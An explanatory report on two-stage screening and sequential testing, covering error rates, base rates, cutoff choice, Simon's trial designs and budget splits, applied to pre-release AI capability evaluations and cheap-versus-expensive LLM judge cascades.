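# Two-Stage Screening and Sequential Testing: How the Designs Work and How They Apply to AI Risk Evaluations

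## What a test must decide, and the two kinds of error

Two-stage screening and sequential testing are statistical designs for reaching a decision without unnecessary testing. In two-stage screening, a tester gives every case a cheap test, then gives a more expensive and accurate test only to the cases that the first one flags. For example, a doctor may order a biopsy only after a suspicious scan. In sequential testing, a tester looks at the results of a single test as they arrive and stops once there is enough evidence to decide. Factories and hospitals have used such designs for decades.

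Developers of large AI models now have a similar problem when they try to find out, before releasing a model, whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. An automated set of questions gives a quick answer, whereas a study of how much the model helps real people can take months to plan, run and analyze (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*). Some developers have published rules for when a worrying score on a quick evaluation requires them to run a slower one. In a two-stage design, the quick test is called the *screening stage*, the slower one is the *confirming stage*, and sending a case from the first to the second is *escalation*.

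### Hypotheses and errors

A statistical test decides between two hypotheses. The tester keeps the *null hypothesis* unless the data are strong evidence against it, in which case the tester adopts the *alternative hypothesis*. Suppose an evaluator has a model repeatedly attempt a hard task, such as breaking into a practice server, starting fresh each time. If the evaluator considers a 20% success rate acceptable and a 40% rate alarming, the null hypothesis can be that the true rate is 20%, and the alternative that it is 40%.

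The evaluator sees only a count of successes, not the true success rate, and has to choose a *cutoff*, the count at which the verdict changes from "clear" to "flag". The cutoff applies to the test score, whereas a *capability threshold* is the level of actual ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards.

The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a safe case that the test flags, and a *miss* is a dangerous case that it clears. Textbooks call these errors type I (rejecting a true null hypothesis) and type II (failing to reject a false one), but which one is the miss depends on which hypothesis is the null, so the plainer names help avoid confusion. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases that a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe cases that it clears. A test with a 10% miss rate therefore has 90% sensitivity.

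With a fixed amount of data, moving the cutoff lowers one error rate but raises the other. Lowering both requires more data or better data. If an evaluator allows ten attempts and flags a model that succeeds at least three times, a model with a 20% success rate is falsely flagged 32% of the time, and a model with a 40% success rate is missed 17% of the time. Raising the cutoff to five successes lowers the false alarm rate to 3% but raises the miss rate to 63%.

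A high sensitivity means little unless the specificity is also known. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to draw out harmful behavior. In one of her illustrations, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. This number is a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, the ratio falls to 1.5 and a failed campaign is hardly evidence of safety, even though the campaign still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models. Measuring that 90% requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories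 routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their procedure detects them.

### Why most flags can be false

The probability that a flagged case is dangerous also depends on the *base rate*, the share of tested cases that are dangerous. The table shows the results of testing 10,000 cases with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Base rate | Dangerous cases flagged | Safe cases flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Dangerous cases cleared |
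|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 500 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 100 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 1 |

The test has the same detection and false alarm rates in every row, but the number of safe cases changes, and with it the number of false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 safe cases for every dangerous one, so when the test flags 90% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones, eleven out of twelve flags are wrong.

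The same result is quicker to calculate in odds. The odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. A flag from this test is nine times as probable for a dangerous case as for a safe one, so odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or one chance in twelve. If a second test of the same quality makes its errors independently of the first, another flag brings the odds to 81 to 99, a probability of 45%. When dangers are rare, a flag from a cheap test is therefore usually a reason to test again rather than to act. Much of the reassurance in the last column of the table comes from the base rate, since at 1% an untested case is already 99% likely to be safe.

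An evaluation of one AI model has no population of cases to count, so the base rate becomes a prior probability, the evaluator's degree of belief before testing that the model is dangerous. Kaur multiplies the odds in this same way for a single model. The prior is the weak point of the calculation. She describes base rates for chemical, biological and nuclear harms as contested and largely unmeasured, and a figure drawn from older, weaker models would probably be too low for a new one.

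### Which side carries the burden of proof

A regulator can presume that a product is safe until someone shows it is dangerous, or the reverse. Statisticians call this presumption the null hypothesis, and the choice of it can decide the outcome of a small test.

In the ten-attempt example, if the null hypothesis is "safe" (a 20% success rate) and the evaluator tolerates at most 5% false alarms, the evaluator flags the model only if it succeeds at least five times. As calculated above, this rule misses an alarming model 63% of the time. If the null hypothesis is "dangerous" (a 40% success rate) and the evaluator tolerates at most 5% misses, the evaluator clears the model only if it succeeds at most once. This rule fails to clear an acceptable model 62% of the time. The same result of three successes in ten therefore passes a model under the first null hypothesis but leaves it under suspicion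 under the second.

When products are presumed safe until shown dangerous, a weak test benefits a developer who wants to release. A small test seldom finds anything, so the developer has no statistical reason to collect more data. By Kaur's figures, if a model responds harmfully once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely cited collection of harmful requests) finds no harmful output 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

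American water regulators have faced the question of which hypothesis a test should start from. Holders of discharge permits have to test whether their wastewater harms small aquatic animals, for instance by reducing the reproduction of water fleas. The traditional procedure, described in the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) training course *Module 6* (2024), starts from the null hypothesis that the wastewater is not toxic. *It is time for changes in the analysis of whole effluent toxicity* argues that this gives laboratories no incentive to do precise work. A noisy experiment rarely detects toxicity, so noise helps the discharger. EPA's newer procedure, the Test of Significant Toxicity, starts from the null hypothesis that the wastewater is toxic, and the discharger has to reject it. In EPA's *NPDES Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010), alpha, the error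 rate that a test limits by design, is therefore the rate of false negatives, or missed toxicity.

A conference paper, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, objects that this reversal presumes every sample toxic until proven otherwise and so raises the risk of false permit violations. A presumption of danger does have that effect when data are scarce. Whether that counts against the method depends on how harmful a false violation is compared with a poisoned river.

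In AI evaluations, missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this is true of studies of "uplift", the increase in a person's ability to do harm when a model helps. They ask for 95% power, which means a miss rate of at most 5% at the smallest effect that matters for safety. Behavioral research usually accepts lower power. They also reject "no significant difference" as grounds for calling a model safe. An experimenter who wants to make that claim should run an equivalence test, in which the model is presumed dangerous until the data show that the effect lies within bounds set beforehand.

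Kaur calculates that if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, release makes sense only after a result that is at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gives harmful responses 1% of the time and a safe model half as often, a test that finds no harmful responses needs 915 prompts to meet this standard. If the unsafe rate is 0.01%, and the safe rate is still half that, it needs about 92,000.

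### A sample size for the 20/40 example

This report uses the 20% and 40% success rates as a running example, the *20/40 example*. If the number of attempts is fixed in advance, how many does the evaluator need to keep both the false alarm rate and the miss rate at 5%?

The share of successes in *n* attempts scatters around the true rate *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a 20% model this is 0.40/√*n*, and for a 40% model it is 0.49/√*n*. When *n* is reasonably large, the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal curve closely, and a normal quantity lands more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average only 5% of the time. The cutoff therefore has to sit 1.645 standard deviations above 20%, to limit false alarms, and also 1.645 standard deviations below 40%, to limit misses. Both conditions hold at once when the two distances exactly fill the gap between the rates,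 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = [ (z₁√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the acceptable rate, 0.20, and p₁ is the alarming rate, 0.40. z₁ reflects the tolerance for false alarms and z₂ the tolerance for misses, and both are 1.645. The square roots measure how much the result of a single attempt varies at each rate, and the denominator is the difference the test has to detect. The formula gives (1.645 × 0.89 / 0.20)² = 53.6, which rounds up to 54 attempts. The cutoff is about 29% successes, so the evaluator flags the model at 16 or more.

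Lowering the miss rate to 1% while keeping the false alarm rate at 5% raises the number of attempts needed from 54 to 81. Narrowing the gap between the two rates being compared raises it much more, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 20% from 30% takes about 200 attempts. In the 20/40 example, the test flags a model with a true rate of 30% a little more than half the time, and the design does not guarantee an error rate for such a model.

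The figure of 54 is an approximation and is slightly too low. An exact binomial calculation for 54 attempts gives a false alarm rate of 6.0% and a miss rate of 4.3%. The smallest test that keeps both rates below 5% has 60 attempts and flags at 18 or more successes. At that size, the choice of null hypothesis doesn't affect the cutoff, which is the same whether the test presumes safety or danger.

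All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator spreads them over groups of similar tasks, results within a group tend to agree, so each adds less information. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to benchmarks, divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of just 0.1, 54 attempts would give about as much information as 28 independent ones.

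### Two ways to test less

Running a cheaper test before a more expensive one can save effort. Vaccaro and colleagues propose this for uplift studies. A statistical model, fitted to earlier experiments, forecasts a new AI model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and researchers run the slow human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crosses a preset threshold. Skipping the second test in some cases saves effort, but it is also dangerous because the second test cannot then correct a miss by the first.

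The other way is to run one test and stop when there is enough evidence. Even the 54-attempt test can end early without changing the decision, because the result is "flag" once the model has succeeded 16 times and "clear" once it has failed 39 times. Stopping at that point takes, on average, fewer than 40 attempts for a model that succeeds 40% of the time and fewer than 49 for one that succeeds 20% of the time. Saving more attempts means stopping before the result is certain, which requires a *stopping rule*, set beforehand, that determines when data collection ends. Without one, a tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first striking figure will raise more false alarms than the nominal 5%.

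The two designs are easy to combine. An evaluator could stop screening early for a model that is clearly weak, move the others to a human trial, and stop that trial as soon as its interim results are decisive.

Early stopping has its roots in factory inspection. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, showed how to protect a buyer against bad batches with as little inspection as possible. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, then set out double sampling. An inspector accepts a batch if a first sample contains few defects, inspects every piece if it contains many, and draws a second sample if the count falls in between. This generally saved more than 10% of the inspection work, and sometimes as much as 50%. Their "consumer's risk" is the chance of accepting a bad batch, a miss, and their "producer's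 risk" corresponds to a false alarm. Double sampling is an early form of stopping when the evidence suffices, but its second stage repeats the same inspection instead of using a more expensive test. Sequential testing itself was developed during the Second World War by the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces Friedman's recollection of how it began. The Navy wanted to compare two designs of projectile, and the standard advice was to fix a number of firings, say 1,000. A Navy captain objected to W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, that an experienced ordnance officer would often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Friedman and Wallis could not turn the objection into a method, so they took it to their colleague Abraham Wald, who did. The government classified the work as restricted, and Wald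 published it in a journal in June 1945 as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, which sets out the sequential probability ratio test.

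## Setting the cutoff at each stage of a two-stage screen

A two-stage screen has two cutoffs. The screening cutoff determines which cases the tester escalates, and the confirming cutoff determines which of those the tester flags. Loosening the screening cutoff sends more cases to the expensive confirming test, while tightening it clears more of the dangerous cases without further testing.

### The screen limits the whole procedure

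Suppose the tester treats a case as dangerous only if both tests flag it, which epidemiologists call testing in series. The sensitivity of the whole procedure is then the screen's sensitivity multiplied by the share of escalated dangerous cases that the confirming test also flags. That share is at most 1, so the procedure cannot be more sensitive than the screen. If the screen catches 80% of dangerous cases, the procedure misses the other 20% even when the confirming test is perfect.

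The calculation is simplest when the two tests make their errors independently. This means that among dangerous cases, and likewise among safe ones, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other. Then

S = s₁ × s₂ and F = f₁ × f₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the screen and the confirming test, f₁ and f₂ are their false alarm rates, and S and F are the rates for the whole procedure. An example in epiR's *Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, a manual page for an epidemiology software package, combines a test that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity with one that has 95% and 85%. In series they reach 85.5% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The false alarm rate falls from 20% for the screen alone to 3%, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%.

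Swapping the order of the tests would not change these rates, since a case is flagged only if it is positive on both. It would change the total cost of testing, because every case gets whichever test comes first.

### When the two tests share errors

Two tests of the same thing often make the same mistakes. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe the usual correction, which adds a covariance to each product:

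S = s₁s₂ + c₊ and F = f₁f₂ + c₋

Here c₊ measures how strongly the two results are associated among dangerous cases, and c₋ does the same among safe cases. Both are zero when the errors are independent. Anyone who has run both tests on the same cases can calculate them. The epiR manual includes this calculation for two tests for a salmon disease. Of 176 infected fish, one test flagged 78.4% and the other 92.6%. The product of these rates is 72.6%, but 134 fish, or 76.1%, tested positive on both, so c₊ is the difference, 0.035.

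Correlation among dangerous cases therefore helps a series design a little, because the two tests miss some of the same cases. Correlation among safe cases hurts it by lowering the specificity of serial testing, as Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) point out in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. In one example from Fanshawe's review, patients with symptoms took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Among the 1,299 who had no cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did.

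If two tests each have 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate, their overall sensitivity is between 80% and 90%, and their overall false alarm rate is between 0% and 10%. If the tests are independent, these rates are 81% and 1%. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore overstate sensitivity by at most one percentage point but understate false alarms by as much as tenfold. The earlier figure of a 45% chance of danger after two flags, at a base rate of 1%, also assumes independence. If the tests always agree, the chance stays at 8%, the same as after one flag.

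Language models share errors too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared a cheap judge, TypeSafe's JEV, with an expensive one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at picking the better of two answers. On 350 difficult pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about five pairs. Both were wrong on 15, and sending more cases from JEV to GPT-6 cannot correct those.

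### How many cases a sensitive screen escalates

As the screen's sensitivity rises, the number of safe cases it escalates grows quickly. Suppose a tester screens 100 cases, 5 of them dangerous. The safe cases' screening scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the dangerous cases' scores follow the same curve shifted up by 2.

To get 95% sensitivity, the tester needs a cutoff that 95% of dangerous cases exceed. On a normal curve, this point lies 1.645 standard deviations below the dangerous cases' average of 2, so the cutoff is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355. About 36% of safe cases also score above 0.355, and the tester has to escalate them too.

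| Screen sensitivity | Cutoff | Dangerous cases escalated | Safe cases escalated | Total escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.01 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 19 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 4.75 | 34.3 | 39 |
| 99% | −0.33 | 4.95 | 59.7 | 65 |

Raising the screen's sensitivity from 84% to 95% takes 20 more confirming tests and catches 0.55 more dangerous cases on average, or about 36 tests for each extra case. Raising it from 95% to 99% takes about 128 tests for each extra case. A better screen would escalate fewer cases at the same sensitivity. If the averages of the two groups were three standard deviations apart instead of two, a screen with 99% sensitivity would escalate 29 cases instead of 65.

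### Choosing the cutoff from costs

The table lists the options but gives no rule for choosing one. If the tester can assign a loss to each kind of error, they can set the cutoff by comparing two expected losses.

Let *p* be the probability that a case is dangerous, given its screening score. Let *C* be the cost of the confirming test, *M* the loss from a miss, and *A* the cost of a false alarm. Clearing the case now costs *pM* on average. Escalating it costs *C*, plus the loss if the case is dangerous and the confirming test misses it, which is *p*(1 − s₂)*M*, plus the cost if the case is safe and the confirming test flags it, which is (1 − *p*)f₂*A*. Escalation is cheaper when

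*p*s₂*M* > *C* + (1 − *p*)f₂*A*

The left side is the loss that the confirming test is expected to prevent, and the right side is what the test is expected to cost, including its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the probability above which the tester should escalate:

*p*\* = (*C* + f₂*A*) / (s₂*M* + f₂*A*)

Li and colleagues credit the general approach of setting a cutoff from the cost of errors to Chow (1970) and Elkan (2001).

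Suppose that a miss is as bad as running 100 confirming tests, that a false alarm is as bad as running 10, and that the confirming test has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate. Then *p*\* = 1.5/90.5, or about 1.7%, so a case is worth escalating even when it is 98% likely to be safe.

The tester still has to turn this probability into a score. For the normal curves above, the likelihood ratio at score *x* is e^(2*x* − 2), and the odds before testing are 5 to 95. Multiplying the two and solving for odds of 1.7% gives a cutoff of 0.43. The screen then has 94% sensitivity and escalates 36 of the 100 cases. Excluding the screen itself, the expected cost equals that of 128 confirming tests, compared with 198 for escalating every case and 500 for clearing every case.

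A wrong estimate of the base rate, or of how bad a miss is compared with a confirming test, gives a wrong cutoff. If a miss is judged as bad as 1,000 confirming tests rather than 100, the best cutoff drops to −0.73 and the tester escalates 78 cases. If the ratio stays at 100 but the base rate is 1% instead of 5%, the best cutoff rises to 1.26 and the screen's sensitivity falls to 77%. A tester who underestimates how common danger is will choose a cutoff that is too high and won't be able to detect the mistake from the cleared cases.

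### Choosing the cutoffs from an allowed miss rate

When nobody can agree on the cost of a miss, the tester can instead set a limit on the overall miss rate and look for the cheapest pair of cutoffs that respects it. If the screen misses a share m₁ of dangerous cases and the confirming test independently misses a share m₂, the overall miss rate is

m = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

which is roughly m₁ + m₂ when both are small. The tester can divide the allowance between the stages in many ways. The next table does this for a limit of 10%, using the same 100 cases and a confirming test whose scores separate dangerous from safe cases by three standard deviations.

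| Missed by the screen | Missed by the confirming test | Cases escalated | Safe cases finally flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 65 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 39 | 2.9 |
| 9% | 1.1% | 29 | 5.8 |

In this example, allowing the screen to miss only 1% takes 26 more confirming tests than the even split and produces just as many false alarms. The confirming test can use a stricter cutoff because it is allowed to miss more, but it also receives about 60 safe cases instead of 34, and the two effects cancel out. Allowing the screen to miss 9% takes 10 fewer confirming tests than the even split but doubles the number of false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of each stage.

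The formula for m assumes independent errors, but a tester who doesn't know how the errors are correlated can still keep the overall miss rate within m by choosing m₁ and m₂ that add up to no more than m. This works because the share of dangerous cases that at least one test misses cannot exceed the sum of the two miss rates, however much the errors overlap. In the example, this means allowing a 5% miss rate at each stage, which is only slightly stricter than the formula requires. The guarantee holds only if m₂ is the confirming test's miss rate on all dangerous cases. A miss rate measured only on cases that the screen flagged may be different, and Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates that ignore such selective testing are generally biased.

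A confirming cutoff like the ones in this table also ignores how high a case scored on the screen, which can make the final selection worse than using the screen alone. Lagziel and Lehrer (2022), in *Dynamic screening*, imagine a government that has enough preventive medicine for 5% of a population and wants to treat the people at highest risk. It can treat the top 5% on a cheap, noisy test, or it can give the top 10% a second test that is 20% more accurate and treat the half with the higher risk scores on that test. In their model, the people selected by the two-stage procedure have a lower average risk than those selected by the single test. The looser first cutoff lets in people at lower risk, and noise in the second test then ranks some of them above people at higher risk. The effect reverses when there is enough medicine for most of the population, and a long series of lenient stages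 approaches a perfect selection.

In Lagziel and Lehrer's model, the government decides on the second score alone. If it used both scores, it could do no worse than with one test, because it could always ignore the second. If the scores are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. In the 100-case example, the rule is then to flag a case when 2*x* + 3*y* exceeds a fixed number, where *x* is the screening score and *y* is the confirming score. A case that barely passed the screen therefore needs a higher confirming score than one that passed easily.

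### Clear, escalate or conclude

Some screening scores are so high that a confirming test adds little. A three-way rule therefore uses two cutoffs on the screen. The tester clears cases below the lower cutoff, concludes that cases above the upper one are dangerous, and escalates only those in between. Fanshawe and colleagues list this rule as "believe the extreme".

Factory inspectors have long worked this way, using the double sampling that Dodge and Romig introduced. SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* calls the two cutoffs on the first sample the acceptance number and the rejection number. DoD's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991), a US Department of Defense table, is designed to reject batches with 10% or more defects nine times out of ten. For a batch of 151 to 400 items, the inspector draws 32, accepts the batch if there are no defects, and rejects it if there are four or more. With one, two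 or three defects, the inspector draws another 32 and accepts the batch if the two samples together have at most three defects.

Under this plan, a batch with 1% defects needs 41 inspections on average instead of 64, but bad batches pass slightly more often. By a binomial approximation, a batch with 10% defects passes 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% if the inspector always drew all 64 items and used the same limit of three defects. The extra 1.4 points come entirely from bad batches that show no defects in the first sample. Rejecting early adds no errors, because a batch with four defects in the first sample has already exceeded the limit for both samples combined.

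The same cost calculation sets the upper cutoff. Concluding "dangerous" without a confirming test has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, from false alarms. With the costs above, this is lower than the expected cost of escalating once *p* exceeds 44%, which corresponds to a screening score of 2.34. Of the 100 cases, about three score that high, and one of the three is safe. Skipping the confirming test for these cases lowers the expected cost because the test misses 10% of dangerous cases, and each miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Compared with the two-way rule, the three-way rule raises overall sensitivity from 85% to 88%, lowers the number of confirming tests from 36 to 34, and raises the number of false alarms from 1.6 to 2.4. The total cost falls from 128 to 116. Overall sensitivity still cannot exceed the share of dangerous cases above the lower cutoff, here 94%.

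A three-way rule works only if the screen gives low confidence to the verdicts it gets wrong. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV, which returns a probability for each possible verdict. They treated the largest probability as JEV's confidence, accepted verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, and sent the rest, 23% of 4,850 judgments, to GPT-6. On the accepted cases, JEV was 94.7% accurate and GPT-6 was 94.4% accurate. On the escalated cases, GPT-6 was 75.0% accurate and JEV was 67.7% accurate. The combination was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost a third as much.

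When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 7.9% of the pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborately written, but on only 1.5% of the pairs in which the better answer was. On free-form text with no reference to check against, JEV's accuracy was close to chance while its average confidence was 0.91, so no confidence cutoff could have made the procedure work there.

### Computing the cutoffs together

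A tester who sets each cutoff separately can get the error rates of the whole procedure wrong. Phase II cancer trials, which check whether a new drug shrinks tumors in enough patients to justify a larger study, are a well-worked example. *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (Simon, 1989) tabulates designs that treat as few patients as possible when the drug does not work.

Suppose a 10% response rate makes a drug uninteresting and a 30% rate makes it promising. The investigators accept a 5% chance of recommending an uninteresting drug (a false alarm) and a 20% chance of dropping a promising one (a miss). Simon's optimal design treats 10 patients and stops if at most one responds. Otherwise it continues to a total of 29 patients and recommends the drug only if more than five of the 29 respond. If the true rate is 10%, the trial stops after the first stage 74% of the time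 and treats 15 patients on average.

The two cutoffs depend on each other. A trial that always treated 29 patients and required more than five responses would have a false alarm rate of 6.4%, above the 5% limit. Stopping early lowers this rate to 4.7% because it ends some trials of ineffective drugs that would have passed the final cutoff by luck. It also rejects some promising drugs: one with a 30% response rate fails the first stage 15% of the time, which accounts for about three quarters of the allowed 20% miss rate.

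Simon found his designs by having a program search every combination of total sample size, first-stage size and first cutoff. For each combination, the program found the highest final cutoff that kept misses within the limit, then checked the false alarm rate with exact binomial probabilities. Among the designs that passed, it kept the one with the smallest expected number of patients. Earlier rules controlled both errors less carefully. A widely used design by Gehan stops if none of the first 14 patients respond, because a drug with a 20% response rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But Simon notes that even a drug with a 5% response rate has a 51% chance of at least one response among 14 patients, and so of passing the first stage.

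Sometimes a smaller maximum matters more than the smallest average. In the 10% against 30% case, Simon's "minimax" design treats at most 25 patients, compared with 29 for the optimal design, but it treats 19.5 on average instead of 15 when the drug does not work. For the 20/40 example with a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the optimal design stops after 19 attempts if four or fewer succeed and otherwise runs to 54. The minimax design has a maximum of 45. If the true rate is 20%, the optimal design averages 30.4 attempts and the minimax design 31.2, so the minimax design adds less than one attempt on average and cuts the maximum by nine. *Adaptive two-stage designs in phase II clinical trials* (2006) describes designs in which the size of the second stage depends on the result of the first.

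Simon's trials can stop early only to drop a drug. He argues that there is an ethical need to stop giving patients an inactive drug, but that investigators often want more data on an active one. When the same design is used to test a model for a dangerous ability, stopping early clears the model. In the 20/40 design with 19 attempts in the first stage, a model with a 40% success rate is cleared at that stage 7% of the time, which accounts for most of the total miss rate of just under 10%.

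### Cutoffs fitted on few labeled cases

Simon could calculate his error rates exactly because counts of successes follow a known distribution. Screening test scores rarely do, so the tester has to estimate the cutoff from cases whose true status is known, and usually few of those cases are dangerous. In the bowel cancer data, the first stool test found 9 of 10 cancers, so its estimated sensitivity was 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55.5% to 99.7%.

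A cutoff estimated from ten dangerous cases is about as uncertain. Suppose the tester in the 100-case example knows the shape of the score curves but has to estimate the average score of dangerous cases from ten of them. The standard error of that average is 1/√10, or 0.32. A cutoff meant to give 95% sensitivity will then actually give anywhere from about 85% to 99%, and it will escalate anywhere from 20 to 62 cases. To be 95% sure of reaching the target, the tester has to lower the cutoff by 1.645 standard errors, which raises the typical number of escalated cases, and therefore of confirming tests, from 39 to 59.

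Li and colleagues measured this effect with a cascade that used JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 as the backup. They wanted the lowest confidence cutoff at which the cascade would lose no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. On each labeled item, they recorded a loss if only GPT-6 was right and a gain if only the cascade was right. They compared two rules for choosing the cutoff. The point rule accepts a cutoff if accuracy in the sample drops by at most two points. The lower-bound rule subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the measured change in accuracy and accepts the cutoff only if the result is no worse than −2 points.

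On 100 labeled pairs from a new set of tasks, a cutoff of 0.9 lost exactly two points, so it passed the point rule. Its lower bound was −4.3 points, so the lower-bound rule moved the cutoff to 0.95, where the sample showed no loss. To measure how often each rule fails, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew small labeled samples from 1,850 pairs, chose a cutoff, and scored it on the remaining pairs. With the point rule, the true loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of the draws, and larger samples did not help. The point rule picks the most permissive cutoff that passes on the sample, so it tends to pick one that passed by luck. The lower-bound rule failed in about 5% of draws with 96 labels. Fitting a separate cutoff for each of the two benchmarks in the pool reduced this to 0.6%, because a cutoff that was safe on the easy benchmark had been letting through errors on the hard one. Failure rates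 on new tasks would probably be higher, because every sample came from the same pool.

In a live test on 570 further pairs from two new sets of tasks, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly when the lower-bound rule chose the cutoffs. However, the rule was so cautious that it lost much of the potential saving. The cascade escalated 74% of pairs and cost about three quarters as much as using GPT-6 alone. A fixed cutoff of 0.9 would have escalated 60% and lost half a point of accuracy, well within the tolerance, but nobody could have known that before the test.

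The lower-bound formula fails when the sample contains no disagreements, because the standard error is then zero and any cutoff passes, however few labels there are. An exact binomial calculation avoids this. If the cascade loses none of 100 items, the true loss rate could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out a 2% loss rate with 95% confidence takes 149 items without a loss. The same arithmetic applies to a screen's sensitivity. To claim 95% sensitivity with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 dangerous cases, all flagged by the screen. To claim 99% sensitivity with the same confidence, the tester needs 299.

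## Dividing a budget between the stages

The cutoffs in the previous section assume that the tester can pay for as many confirming tests as the calculation calls for. Often the total budget is fixed instead, and money spent on the screen is no longer available for confirming tests. Suppose the tester screens *m* cases *r*₁ times each at a cost of *c*₁ per run, escalates *k* of them, and runs the confirming test *r*₂ times on each of those at a cost of *c*₂ per run. The budget *B* then has to cover

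*B* = *c*₁*r*₁*m* + *c*₂*r*₂*k*

Repeating the screen makes it more accurate. If the errors in separate runs are independent, averaging *r* runs divides the noise by √*r*. If the average scores of dangerous and safe cases are two standard deviations apart with one run, they are 2√*r* standard deviations apart with *r* runs. The table applies this to the earlier example of 100 cases, 5 of them dangerous, with a screen that costs 1 unit per run, a confirming test that costs 10, and a budget of 500.

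| Screening runs per case | Spent on screening | Confirming tests left | Dangerous cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 95.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 30 | 98.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 20 | 99.3% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 99.1% |

The best plan spends 60% of the money on the cheap test, but this assumes that errors are independent between runs. If half of the variance in the screen's error is the same in every run, the last column becomes 95.3%, 95.4%, 92.8% and 83.8%, and there is almost no reason to repeat the screen. For example, a set of questions that doesn't test a dangerous skill will miss it however many times the model takes the test.

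### Screening a chemical library

Drug researchers face this problem in high-throughput screening, where a laboratory puts thousands or millions of compounds through a two-stage screen. Feng, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control*, note that most laboratories measure each compound only once in the first stage, which leads to many misses.

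Their design maximizes the expected number of confirmed compounds within the budget, subject to a limit on the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of confirmed compounds that are useless. They set no such limit on the first stage, which only shortens the list. After the second stage, the researcher calculates the probability that each compound is useless given its measurement, sorts the compounds from lowest to highest probability, and confirms them in that order as long as the average probability among the confirmed compounds stays below the limit. This controls the false discovery rate because that average equals the expected share of confirmed compounds that are useless.

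No simple formula gives the best split of the budget, so a program tries every combination of *r*₁ and *k*. For each one, it calculates how many confirming runs the remaining money allows and simulates the whole experiment 100 times. It then selects the combination that confirms the most compounds. Feng and colleagues applied this method to a real library of 51,840 compounds that other researchers had screened for a possible Alzheimer's treatment. They estimated that about 1.3% of the compounds, roughly 680, were useful. They did not know the actual costs, so they assumed a budget of $500,000 and a screening cost of $1 per run. They also assumed that the confirming test was three times as precise as the screen.

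| Cost of a confirming run | Screening runs per compound | Compounds escalated | Confirming runs per compound | Useful compounds confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 7 | 4,936 | 13 | 524 |
| $10 | 7 | 1,836 | 7 | 486 |
| $50 | 6 | 1,136 | 3 | 444 |

When the confirming test becomes 25 times as expensive, the best number of screening runs barely changes, but the number of escalated compounds falls by more than three quarters. Screening takes 73% of the budget in the first row and 62% in the last. The laboratory loses only 15% of its useful finds at the higher price. All these figures come from simulations of a fitted model that assumes independent errors, so they probably overstate the value of repeating the screen.

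### Which cases to confirm

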